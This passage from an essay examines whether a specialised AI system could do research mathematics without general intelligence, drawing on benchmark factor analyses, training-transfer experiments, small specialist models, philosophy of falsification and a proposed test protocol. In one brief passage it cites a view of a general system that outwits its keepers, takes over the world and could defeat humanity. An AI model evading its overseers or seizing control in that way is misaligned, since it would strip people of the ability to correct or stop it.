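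Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. But changing the scale of the scores without accounting for size gave almost the same three factors, so the change of scale seems to account for most of the shift from one dominant factor to three. The number of factors also depends partly on the analyst's choice. If three factors rise and fall together, a statistician can add a general factor above them, as psychologists do for human abilities.

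The general factor may be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the factor accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 on, when developers began training models to reason at length. The 64% figure comes from four models, so it is at most weak evidence.

Krakauer also subtracted the general factor from the scores on five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but the subtraction would produce roughly this result anyway. The five benchmarks had almost equal weight in the general factor, so what remains of each model's scores must add up to about zero. A higher remainder on one benchmark therefore means lower remainders on the others,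 which makes the average correlation among the five about −0.25. The positive correlation of 0.59 that remained between competition mathematics and graduate-level science is more informative, because it suggests that they share something that the other benchmarks don't.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, question whether intelligence tests predict much. They compared models' scores on the ARC puzzles with their scores for answering questions, extracting names from text and programming, and with a ranking based on which answers people prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles often did no better on the other measures. They show this in charts without calculating correlations, so it is hard to say how weak the link is. This pattern also fits the Tiny Recursive Model's success on the same puzzles.

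They conclude that researchers should measure generality directly, as performance across many tasks, without assuming that a hidden quantity called intelligence causes it. The strong hypothesis can be stated in these terms because it concerns what a system can learn and do. Its proponents would then need another explanation for why skill at research mathematics and broad competence would have to occur together.

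### How abilities can correlate without depending on each other

Language models' abilities in different domains could rise together because larger models are better at everything, even if no ability depends on another. Similarly, rich countries have more dentists and more pianos than poor ones because they are richer, though neither depends on the other.

Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with model size. (The 0.8 figures are invented.) The correlation that would remain among models of equal size is:

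> (0.73 − 0.8 × 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8²) = 0.09 ÷ 0.36 = 0.25

Most of the apparent link between the two abilities would then come from size. The real effect of size is smaller. Ilić and Gignac measured a correlation of 0.54 between their general factor and the number of parameters, and using 0.54 instead of 0.8 gives 0.62. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so Krakauer removed the effect of release date, and the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71.

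So neither size nor age explains most of the pattern. These studies didn't measure other shared causes, such as the amount and quality of the training text. A developer who can afford more text usually buys more of it on every subject.

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that a general factor can appear even if no general ability exists. If there are 100 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on 70 of them at random, any two tests will share about 49 skills, and their scores will have a correlation of about 49/70, or 0.7. That is close to the figure for language models, although the example includes no single mechanism for thinking.

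Thomson's account still provides some support for the strong hypothesis. A system built with only the 70 skills that mathematics uses would also have about 70% of the skills that any other test uses, so the specialist would be fairly broad by accident. If each test used only ten skills, the overlap would be about one skill and the specialist would be narrow. A defender of the hypothesis therefore doesn't need Ruthenis's single mechanism, but has to show that research mathematics uses most of the skills there are.

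### A population's factor and one system's breadth

A general factor describes a group, so it can't show how any one member works or how broad its abilities are. *I.G* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares two systems with the same average on five tasks. One scores between 0.75 and 0.85 on every task, while the other scores a perfect 1 on four and 0 on the fifth. A single summary score would be the same for both, but the first seems more general.

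Even a very general system will do better on easy tasks than on hard ones, so the variation in its scores doesn't by itself measure generality. Hernández-Orallo therefore arranges tasks by difficulty and calls a system general if it can do nearly everything up to some level and little above it. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond, while another solves half the tasks at every level up to 10. Both have the same capability, which is the area under a graph of success against difficulty (1 × 5 and 0.5 × 10). Generality is 1 divided by the "spread" of a system's successes. The first system has a spread of zero, so its generality is infinite. The second system's successes are scattered, with a spread of 5, so its generality is 0.2.

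On this measure, a weak system can be perfectly general, and a theorem prover that fails at simple tasks outside mathematics is not general, however deep its theorems are. Limited resources also don't force a system to specialise, because it can use them on all the easy tasks instead of a few hard ones. The result depends on who decides what is difficult, though, because checking a 10,000-line proof is hard for a person but easy for a computer.

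### Training a model on mathematics alone

Experiments can go further than correlations by changing one ability and measuring the effect on others. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) further trained a general model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics only, in two ways. One version used reinforcement learning, with a reward whenever the model's own solution reached the right answer. The other learned to imitate correct solutions written by a larger model. The table gives scores out of 100.

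| Test | Before | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |

The two versions became almost equally good at mathematics, but one also improved at programming and common sense while the other became much worse at both. Whether a model's other abilities improve or decline as it gets better at mathematics therefore depends on how it learns mathematics. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's internal workings and choice of words far more than reinforcement learning did, even on questions unrelated to mathematics. They also tested more than 20 models from other developers,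 and most of those that were good at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other domains.

Training in mathematics may transfer to other domains better than training in other subjects does. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that a model trained only on mathematics improved more in other domains than one trained only on programming.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, compared four subjects by training a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time, again with reinforcement learning. The logic problems concern islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The figures are gains in percentage points.

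| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on puzzles about liars improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. The puzzles probably didn't teach it algebra. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's original training had already included a lot of mathematics, and that almost any practice at reasoning helped the model use it.

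Some of the gains may come from better-formatted answers rather than greater ability. The science test has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started at about 10%, which suggests that it often failed to answer in the required form. Training on mathematics raised its score to just under 20%, still worse than guessing. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes the same problem in a model trained to find counterexamples to false theorems. That model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 13% to 55% after the first stage of training, partly because it had learned to lay out its answers properly.

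The logic column is harder to explain away. Training on logic raised the model's score on new logic problems from 21% to almost 98%, while training on any other subject raised it to 33% at most. Yet the logic-trained model improved little on puzzles. Training one ability can also weaken another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38% to 25%, about the level of guessing.

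These experiments show that a developer can make abilities diverge, at least in small models. But all of them began with a model already trained on text about a vast range of subjects, so they don't show whether the models could have done the mathematics without that training.

### Small models that match much larger ones

Specialist models provide more direct evidence on this question. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) compares VibeThinker-1.5B, which the Chinese company Weibo released in November 2025, with DeepSeek R1, a general reasoning model from January 2025. VibeThinker-1.5B has 1.5 billion parameters, and R1 has 671 billion, almost 450 times as many.

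| Test | VibeThinker-1.5B | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| First mathematics contest | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| Second mathematics contest | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| Third mathematics contest | 50.4 | 41.7 |
| Programming | 55.9 | 65.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 46.7 | 71.5 |

VibeThinker is a small model that lags far behind larger ones in knowledge and somewhat behind in programming, but not in contest mathematics. If solving contest problems depended on broad knowledge of other subjects, a model this small should have done much worse at them.

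Still, VibeThinker is less narrow than EQP. It can write programs, and its science score is well above the 25% expected from guessing. It also started as a mathematical version of Qwen2.5, a family of general language models, so broad training contributed to it indirectly.

Limite 1B, from November 2026, had narrower training. Its developers trained it from scratch for mathematics on 237 billion tokens, about one-sixtieth of the text used to train Llama 3. The data consisted of problems with solutions, synthetic mathematical text, and carefully chosen web pages on science and engineering. According to *Limite 1B* (2026), the model has one billion parameters and competes with models that have several billion to tens of billions. It solves one problem at a time and isn't meant for conversation. Even within mathematics, it may struggle with knowledge of the literature and with formal proofs.

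That last weakness matters because research mathematicians need to know what others have already proved. A contest problem, by contrast, contains everything the solver needs, has a known answer and takes a good student about an hour. Limite and VibeThinker therefore refute the strong hypothesis only if its list includes contest mathematics. AlphaProof had already shown that contest mathematics was a poor choice for that list.

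Small specialist models can also be fragile. *From Abstract to Contextual* (2026) rewrote contest problems as realistic situations, so that a solver had to work out what the mathematical question was. On the harder version, a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters lost over four-fifths of its score, falling from 41.7% to 7.5%. One with 14 billion parameters lost about half, falling from 67.5% to 35.4%.

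This comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and specialisation. A defender of the strong hypothesis could say that the small model had only learned to recognise contest questions and never understood the mathematics, but a general model with 1.5 billion parameters might be just as fragile. A better test would compare a large specialist with a generalist of the same size, trained with the same amount of computing power, but few developers have a commercial reason to build the large specialist.

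### Does a distilled specialist count?

Developers often make small models by distillation, training a "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Suppose someone distils a theorem prover from one of the best general models of 2026, and the prover settles an important conjecture but can't learn anything outside mathematics. It isn't obvious whether this would count as mathematical ability without general intelligence.

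I think it would. A teacher that has finished teaching is one of the system's makers, who don't count as part of it. But if the student merely repeats a proof its teacher had already found, the teacher did the task.

A defender could fall back on the claim that people must build a general system before they can build the specialist. This is a different hypothesis, about how to make a system rather than what it must be able to do, and it could be true even if the strong hypothesis is false. If it is true, narrow tools won't make general AI unnecessary, because making them would require general AI first. It isn't true of every hard task, since neither EQP nor AlphaFold had a general AI system as its teacher. Limite might be a counterexample in contest mathematics, but only if no general model wrote its synthetic training text.

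Distillation also makes it harder to tell how narrow a student is. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), students answered questions and learned from a teacher's feedback on their answers. They generally improved at mathematics even when all the questions were about programming or science, and the choice of teacher often mattered more than the subject of the questions. Perhaps the teacher passed on its mathematical ability through feedback on unrelated answers, or perhaps the practice brought out mathematical ability the students already had, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment. Either way, a student trained only on questions about one subject may be good at others, so testers have to measure its breadth rather than infer it from the training questions.

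### Strange intelligence

Because these models' scores are uneven, it may not make sense to call one system more intelligent than another. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that we can't rank minds on a single line from narrow AI through human-level AI to superintelligence. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to weight them.

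For example, suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in conversation, and another scores 60 in both. If the two subjects count equally, the first system has the higher average, 65 to 60. If conversation counts double, the second does, 60 to about 57, even though neither system has changed.

The general factor is a partial answer to this argument. When abilities rise and fall together, most choices of weights give a similar ranking, and abilities correlate strongly enough across language models for a single score to be quite informative. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a single scale loses so much information because correlations are weak. But there is no such pattern across a group that includes chess programs, protein predictors, octopuses and people.

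Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange" intelligence, with superhuman skills and blind spots that few humans share. An image classifier, for example, may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They argue that such errors don't prove the system has understood nothing, as critics often claim. They compare the errors to people's mistakes about optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a mind that didn't make them, but which nobody takes to mean that people lack general intelligence.

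Bizarre failures on one task or a small range of tasks don't disprove general intelligence, which is also why a failed Turing test is such weak evidence against it. But if a system can't learn chemistry, contract law or cookery, even with good teaching, the failure is too broad to dismiss as an isolated gap and counts against general intelligence.

Excelling at one kind of task doesn't prove general intelligence. Language models can beat the average person on an IQ test, but the test was designed for people, in whom puzzle-solving may go along with other abilities that a machine might lack.

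According to the strong hypothesis, this second warning has exceptions, such as original mathematics. Its defenders would need to explain why original mathematics differs from IQ puzzles, chess and contest problems, where inferring generality from success has failed or would be unsafe. Ruthenis answers that a new field of mathematics requires concepts that no training could have supplied. The transfer experiments don't test this, because they all measure performance on problems that someone already knew how to solve.

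## Why is the hypothesis hard to test, and what would a fair test fix in advance?

An experiment can test the strong general intelligence hypothesis only in combination with auxiliary assumptions. Suppose a system proves an important theorem but cannot learn chemistry. This refutes the hypothesis only if the theorem was on the list of important tasks, the system proved it without a person's help, and an inability to learn chemistry shows that a system isn't general. A defender can give up one of these assumptions instead of the hypothesis.

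The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives one of his examples. Newton thought light was a stream of particles, which implied that it should travel faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault's experiment found that it travels more slowly in water, as it should if light is a wave. Duhem argued that the result counted against Newton's assumptions as a group, including those about how water acts on the particles, and could not show which of them was wrong. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge, holding that people can keep any belief "come what may" if they change enough of their other beliefs, though they usually make the smallest change they can. A committed defender of the strong hypothesis will therefore tend to blame the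 test when a result goes against it.

Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit by proposing another unseen planet, Vulcan. According to Gershman (2019), he died convinced that Vulcan existed, and many astronomers reported seeing it. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without Vulcan.

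Tests of AI have auxiliary assumptions too. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a program reads that councillors refused some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and has to say who "they" are. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", the answer changes from the councillors to the demonstrators. The designers assumed that only common sense could supply the answer. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, points out that "feared" might be more strongly associated with councillors in ordinary text, in which case a program could do well by knowing which words go together.

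### Tasks that drop off the list

Chess is the best-known task that people stopped associating with general intelligence after machines mastered it. The computer scientist John McCarthy reputedly complained that "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*). The critic who argued with Ruthenis listed logic, planning, strategy games, language and art as abilities that all once seemed to need a core of generality. Defenders of the hypothesis make it untestable if they keep deciding that a task doesn't need general intelligence once a machine can do it.

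People can also have honest reasons to stop treating a task as a test of general intelligence. Roitblat thinks that people accused of moving the goalposts are tacitly recognizing that a system can solve a problem without general intelligence. Someone who changed their mind about chess after Deep Blue had learned something. Changing their mind becomes a problem when they forget that an earlier version of their view was wrong.

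The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes a similar problem that the philosopher studied in mathematics. Euler's formula says that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus edges plus faces is 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a square picture frame with mitred corners gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. A mathematician could reply that a picture frame isn't a proper solid. If mathematicians exclude every exception this way, the formula ends up applying only to the shapes that obey it. A better response is to find the step in the proof that fails for the picture frame, and exclude only the shapes for which that step fails.

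Defenders of the strong hypothesis could publish a dated list of tasks, with the reason each one needs general intelligence. Hofstadter, for example, thought that chess required the ability to step outside the system. Deep Blue won without it, so any other task listed for that reason would also have lost its justification. With the reasons in writing, defenders couldn't quietly replace a failed task with another that rests on the same mistake.

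### Success does not reveal the method

Roitblat says that people who infer general intelligence from success are "affirming the consequent". They reason that a general intelligence would solve the problem, that the system solved it, and that the system is therefore general. This is invalid because a system without general intelligence might also solve the problem, just as you can't tell who took the cookies merely because they are missing.

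If the strong hypothesis were true, success at any task on the list would show that a system is general, since only a general system could do those tasks. But using that inference to test the hypothesis would be circular.

Roitblat illustrates the problem with a puzzle. A chessboard with two opposite corners cut off has 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover it? One method is to try every arrangement, and a complete board has over 12 million. The other is to notice that opposite corners have the same colour and that each domino covers one square of each colour. The cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover it.

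Trying every arrangement of dominoes and arguing from the colours of the squares both give the answer "no", and so would a system that had only read the puzzle before. A tester can tell these apart by changing the puzzle. On a 20 by 20 board, trying every arrangement would take far too long, but the colour argument is just as quick. If the tester instead removes one square of each colour from the ordinary board, dominoes can always cover the rest, so a system that has memorised "no" will get it wrong.

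Changing the puzzle reveals something about the system's method but can't show that the system is general, because an engineer could build the argument about colours into a program that only solves tiling puzzles. Roitblat notes that even a pocket calculator can solve an almost unlimited number of problems, all of the same type. A tester therefore also needs tasks of quite different types.

### Systems built for the test

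In *General intelligence test*, Armstrong remarks that anyone who has the questions in advance can write an algorithm that aces the test. Practice also helps people. Roitblat cites College Board figures that put the gain from 20 hours of practice at 115 points on the SAT, an American university entrance test. Language models can draw on far more practice material than a student could get through in that time.

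One remedy is to measure learning instead of skill, as Chollet does. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, recommends "dynamic testing", which measures how fast a score rises. Suppose a week of lessons raises one system's score on a bookkeeping exam from 80 to 81 and another's from 20 to 60. Wang would say the first system is still more skilled, but the second is more intelligent because it learned faster.

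This remedy is limited because a system that already scores 98 has almost no room to improve. The tester needs subjects new to the system, or a harder exam. Wang also argues that any choice of problems biases the result, so each test supplies some evidence but none can settle the matter. It therefore helps to use several unrelated subjects, and to have someone outside the company choose them after its engineers have finished the system.

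### Weak general systems and advanced specialised ones

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis describes two easy cases. A system that produces only gibberish isn't general, and one that has just outwitted its keepers and taken over the world surely is. Between these extremes, a weak general system and an advanced specialised one may behave much the same. In a weak general system, the general part contributes only "a rounding error", so experiments on such a system would mainly reveal its specialised habits.

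The proof Ruthenis would accept is the invention of a new science, but a system capable of that could already defeat humanity. Such a test might settle the scientific question, though too late to help anyone decide whether the system was safe to build.

Ruthenis would rather look inside the system with tools that recognise the core of general intelligence. Researchers could run such tools throughout training and stop as soon as the core appeared, but Ruthenis wrote in 2023 that suitable tools did not exist. Researchers would also need to know what to look for. Roitblat notes that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected 70 definitions of intelligence, but argues that nobody has a plausible theory of general intelligence.

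The strong hypothesis itself makes this problem a little easier. If a task needs general intelligence, then the general part of any system that does the task must contribute substantially. A general part strong enough to prove major theorems should also be able to make some progress in chemistry when someone teaches it the subject. A defender could reply that the system has learned to use its general part only for mathematics. That might be true, but it implies that suitable training would make the system use it elsewhere, which researchers could test.

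### Specialised rivals that nobody built

General models proved the famous theorems of 2026, and no specialised system has a comparable record. This would be strong evidence for the hypothesis if many well-funded teams had tried to build one and failed. But companies have mostly concentrated on general models.

The absence of a specialised rival is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that anyone has seriously tried to build a rival, and that a serious attempt would succeed half the time if the hypothesis is false. There would then be no rival 95% of the time if the hypothesis is false, and 100% of the time if it is true. Someone who was 50% confident in the hypothesis should therefore become only about 51% confident after learning that no rival exists.

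If five teams had made serious attempts and all had failed, the same person's confidence should rise to about 97%. That figure assumes the attempts were independent. Real teams often copy each other's ideas and fail for the same reasons, so the true figure would be lower. The obvious remedy is to pay several teams to try different designs, with as much computing power as a good general model gets, and to publish the failures. This would be expensive, and companies have little reason to do it.

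### Is Popper's standard the right one?

Popper knew about Duhem's problem. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed scientists to save a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption if the change led to new predictions that could also fail. Proposing an eighth planet met this condition, because astronomers could look for it. Popper's example of saving a theory badly was Marxism, whose supporters could blame capitalism's survival on counter-revolutionaries without identifying what the counter-revolutionaries had done or what should happen next.

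Popper also accepted that researchers have to stop arguing at some point and agree to accept certain simple reports of what happened at a particular time and place, which he called basic statements. "This system scored 12% on Tuesday's chemistry exam, after 40 hours of lessons" is a better candidate than "This system isn't general", which is much too theoretical. A test of the strong hypothesis needs an agreed rule for concluding from reports like the exam score that a system isn't general.

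Lakatos thought Popper's standard was too strict, because scientists often rightly keep a theory despite a failed prediction. Copernicus's theory implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves round the sun. Astronomers looked for nearly three centuries before they detected the shift in 1838, and by then they had long accepted that the Earth moves.

Lakatos therefore judged whole research programmes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each has a "hard core" of claims that its supporters protect and a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to surprising new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if they lead to no new predictions, or only to ones that fail.

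For Ruthenis, the hard core would be that a single mechanism underlies all open-ended thinking, and the list of tasks would belong to the protective belt. Taking chess off the list after Deep Blue explained away a failure and predicted nothing new. Limiting the list to open-ended work could be progressive, if defenders also predict that every system which keeps finding worthwhile mathematical problems will quickly learn law and chemistry. Drexler's model of specialised services gives no reason to expect this, so a successful prediction would favour the hypothesis over his model. But degenerating programmes sometimes recover, and Lakatos set no deadline for recovery, so his standard never forces anyone to abandon the hypothesis.

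Gradual updating, also called Bayesian reasoning, uses probabilities to divide the blame. Suppose a defender is 90% confident in the hypothesis and 60% confident that all the auxiliary assumptions are true, and treats the two as independent. There are four possibilities:

- The hypothesis and the assumptions are both true (54%).
- Only the hypothesis is true (36%).
- Only the assumptions are true (6%).
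- Neither is true (4%).

Suppose a system now does a listed task but fails the tests of generality. This rules out the first possibility. If the result was equally likely under the other three, their relative probabilities stay the same, and the probability of the hypothesis becomes 36/46, or 78%. Confidence in the assumptions falls much further, from 60% to 13%, so a defender who blames the test is reasoning correctly.

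The table shows what happens if the defender trusts the assumptions more at the start.

| Confidence in the assumptions before | Confidence in the hypothesis after | Confidence in the assumptions after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 13% |
| 95% | 31% | 66% |
| 99% | 8% | 91% |

The same result can therefore barely change a defender's view or almost reverse it. The best way to make a refutation convincing is to check the assumptions first, for example by confirming that people pass the tests of generality and that systems known to be narrow fail them.

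Michael Strevens argued in *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) that the standard version of this approach begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and he proposed a different version. The table shows why someone might worry, since the verdict depends on people's initial confidence, and they can't use the arithmetic to check whether that confidence was reasonable.

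Popper's standard is still the right one for designing a test, because it requires both sides to commit before they see the result. It is too strict for interpreting the result, because a single failure leaves some doubt about the assumptions, and gradual updating handles that doubt better. Lakatos's distinction is most useful when defenders of the hypothesis later explain why the result doesn't count.

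### A model protocol

A fair test would fix the auxiliary assumptions in advance. Here is one possible protocol for mathematics. The exact numbers are arbitrary, but defenders and critics would both have to agree to them before the test.

1. The task is to settle at least 5 of 200 conjectures that have been open for ten years or more. A neutral panel draws them at random from a published pool of several thousand, after the developers have frozen their system. Defenders write down why they think the task needs general intelligence.
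2. A proof or disproof counts only if Lean accepts it and it settles the agreed formal statement.
3. A team builds a specialised system, and another builds a general system for comparison. Both systems get the same total computing power for training and for the test.
4. Nobody may help either system after the panel draws the conjectures. Every conjecture comes with the same instructions, and a log records everything that people type.
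5. The organisers teach both systems organic chemistry, contract law, bookkeeping, an invented language, hospital triage and map reading. Each subject takes 40 hours, with an exam before and after. Sixty adult volunteers who don't know the subjects take the same lessons and exams.
6. A system is not general if it improves by less than a quarter as much as the average volunteer in at least five of the six subjects. It is general if it improves by at least half as much in at least five. Anything else is undetermined.

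The log is necessary because people easily overlook their own help. Roitblat cites a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues compared doctors with a language model. They reported the model's "standalone" performance, but they had spent a lot of time refining its prompt.

The fifth and sixth points are based on Wang's advice to measure learning in several subjects. The systems may adjust themselves as they learn, but their developers must not give them extra teaching material, because enough of it would let the developers build a new specialist for each subject.

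The protocol also needs controls for false failures. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a self-driving car couldn't submit a chess move even if someone held a chessboard in front of its camera. A theorem prover that reads only formal notation can't take an ordinary law exam, so the organisers would have to translate its lessons and exams into that notation. Some volunteers who already know the notation would take the translated version too. If they learn much less than the other volunteers, the translation is at fault. The organisers would also send the prover some mathematics through the same channel to check that the channel works. Finally, they would teach the six subjects to an older program that everyone agrees is narrow, to check that the program fails.

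| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The specialised system settles enough conjectures and is not general | The hypothesis is false for this task, and tasks listed for the same reason lose their justification |
| It settles enough conjectures but turns out to be general | The hypothesis has passed a hard test, because the builders were trying to keep the system narrow |
| It settles enough conjectures, but its generality is undetermined | No verdict until it has taken more subjects |
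| It settles too few, and the general system settles enough | Good evidence for the efficiency claim, and weak evidence for the strong hypothesis |
| Both systems settle too few | No verdict, because the task may be too hard for the budget |
| A control fails | No verdict until the organisers have repaired the test and run it again |

The fourth verdict is weak because another team might have built a better specialised system. It would be stronger if several teams tried different designs and all failed. If only the specialised system settles enough conjectures and it is not general, the first verdict still applies, and the result also counts against the efficiency claim.

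### One result, step by step

Suppose a team builds a specialised prover and enters it in this test. (All the results are invented.)

The prover settles 9 of the 200 conjectures, and Lean accepts all nine proofs. But according to the log, an engineer reworded one of the nine conjectures after the prover's first attempt failed, so the organisers throw out that proof. The remaining eight are still enough. The general system settles 14.

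Next come the lessons. The table shows how many points each exam score rose.

| Subject | Volunteers' average | General system | Specialised prover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organic chemistry | 38 | 31 | 4 |
| Contract law | 35 | 29 | 2 |
| Bookkeeping | 42 | 40 | 14 |
| Invented language | 30 | 33 | 3 |
| Hospital triage | 33 | 22 | 1 |
| Map reading | 36 | 15 | 5 |

In bookkeeping, the prover improved a third as much as the volunteers, perhaps because the subject involves arithmetic. In the other five subjects it improved less than a quarter as much, so by the agreed rule it is not general. The general system improved at least half as much as the volunteers in every subject except map reading, so it counts as general. Its result also shows that a machine can pass the tests.

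The organisers then check the controls. The volunteers who studied in the prover's notation learned almost as much as the others. The prover had no trouble with mathematics sent through the same channel. The older program learned nothing in any subject.

The protocol's first verdict therefore applies, which is that the strong hypothesis is false if its list includes settling open conjectures from formal statements. A defender who was 90% confident in the hypothesis and 95% confident in the protocol's assumptions should now be about 31% confident in it.

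Defenders could object that the prover settled only eight conjectures, and that these may have been the ones that needed no new ideas. That would be a good reason to choose harder conjectures next time. But the defenders had agreed to a standard of five, so they would have to admit that their original claim was wrong.

They could also point out that people chose the conjectures and wrote the formal statements. That objection is fair, and the result doesn't refute the narrower version of the hypothesis, which is about systems that find their own problems and form their own concepts. Testing that version would take a different protocol. For example, specialists could judge a year of the system's problems and results, mixed with mathematicians' work, without knowing which was which.

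The tests of generality are also open to challenge. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold that there is no sharp break between narrow and general systems. Six different subjects, or a limit of a tenth instead of a quarter, might have changed the verdict. With a limit of a tenth, only contract law and hospital triage would clearly have counted against the prover, and its generality would have been undetermined. The organisers can't avoid arbitrary choices, but they can publish all the scores so readers can see how much the verdict depends on the limit.

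The hardest objection to answer comes from Ruthenis's idea of a weak general intelligence. Perhaps the prover has a general part that is slow to learn anything outside mathematics, and 40 hours was too short. This objection at least predicts that the prover's scores will rise with more lessons. The organisers could test that by giving the prover and a new group of volunteers 400 hours. If the prover catches up, the defender was right to blame the test. If its scores barely move and the defender asks for 4,000 hours without predicting how much it will learn, the objection has become the kind of rescue that Popper and Lakatos both warned about.
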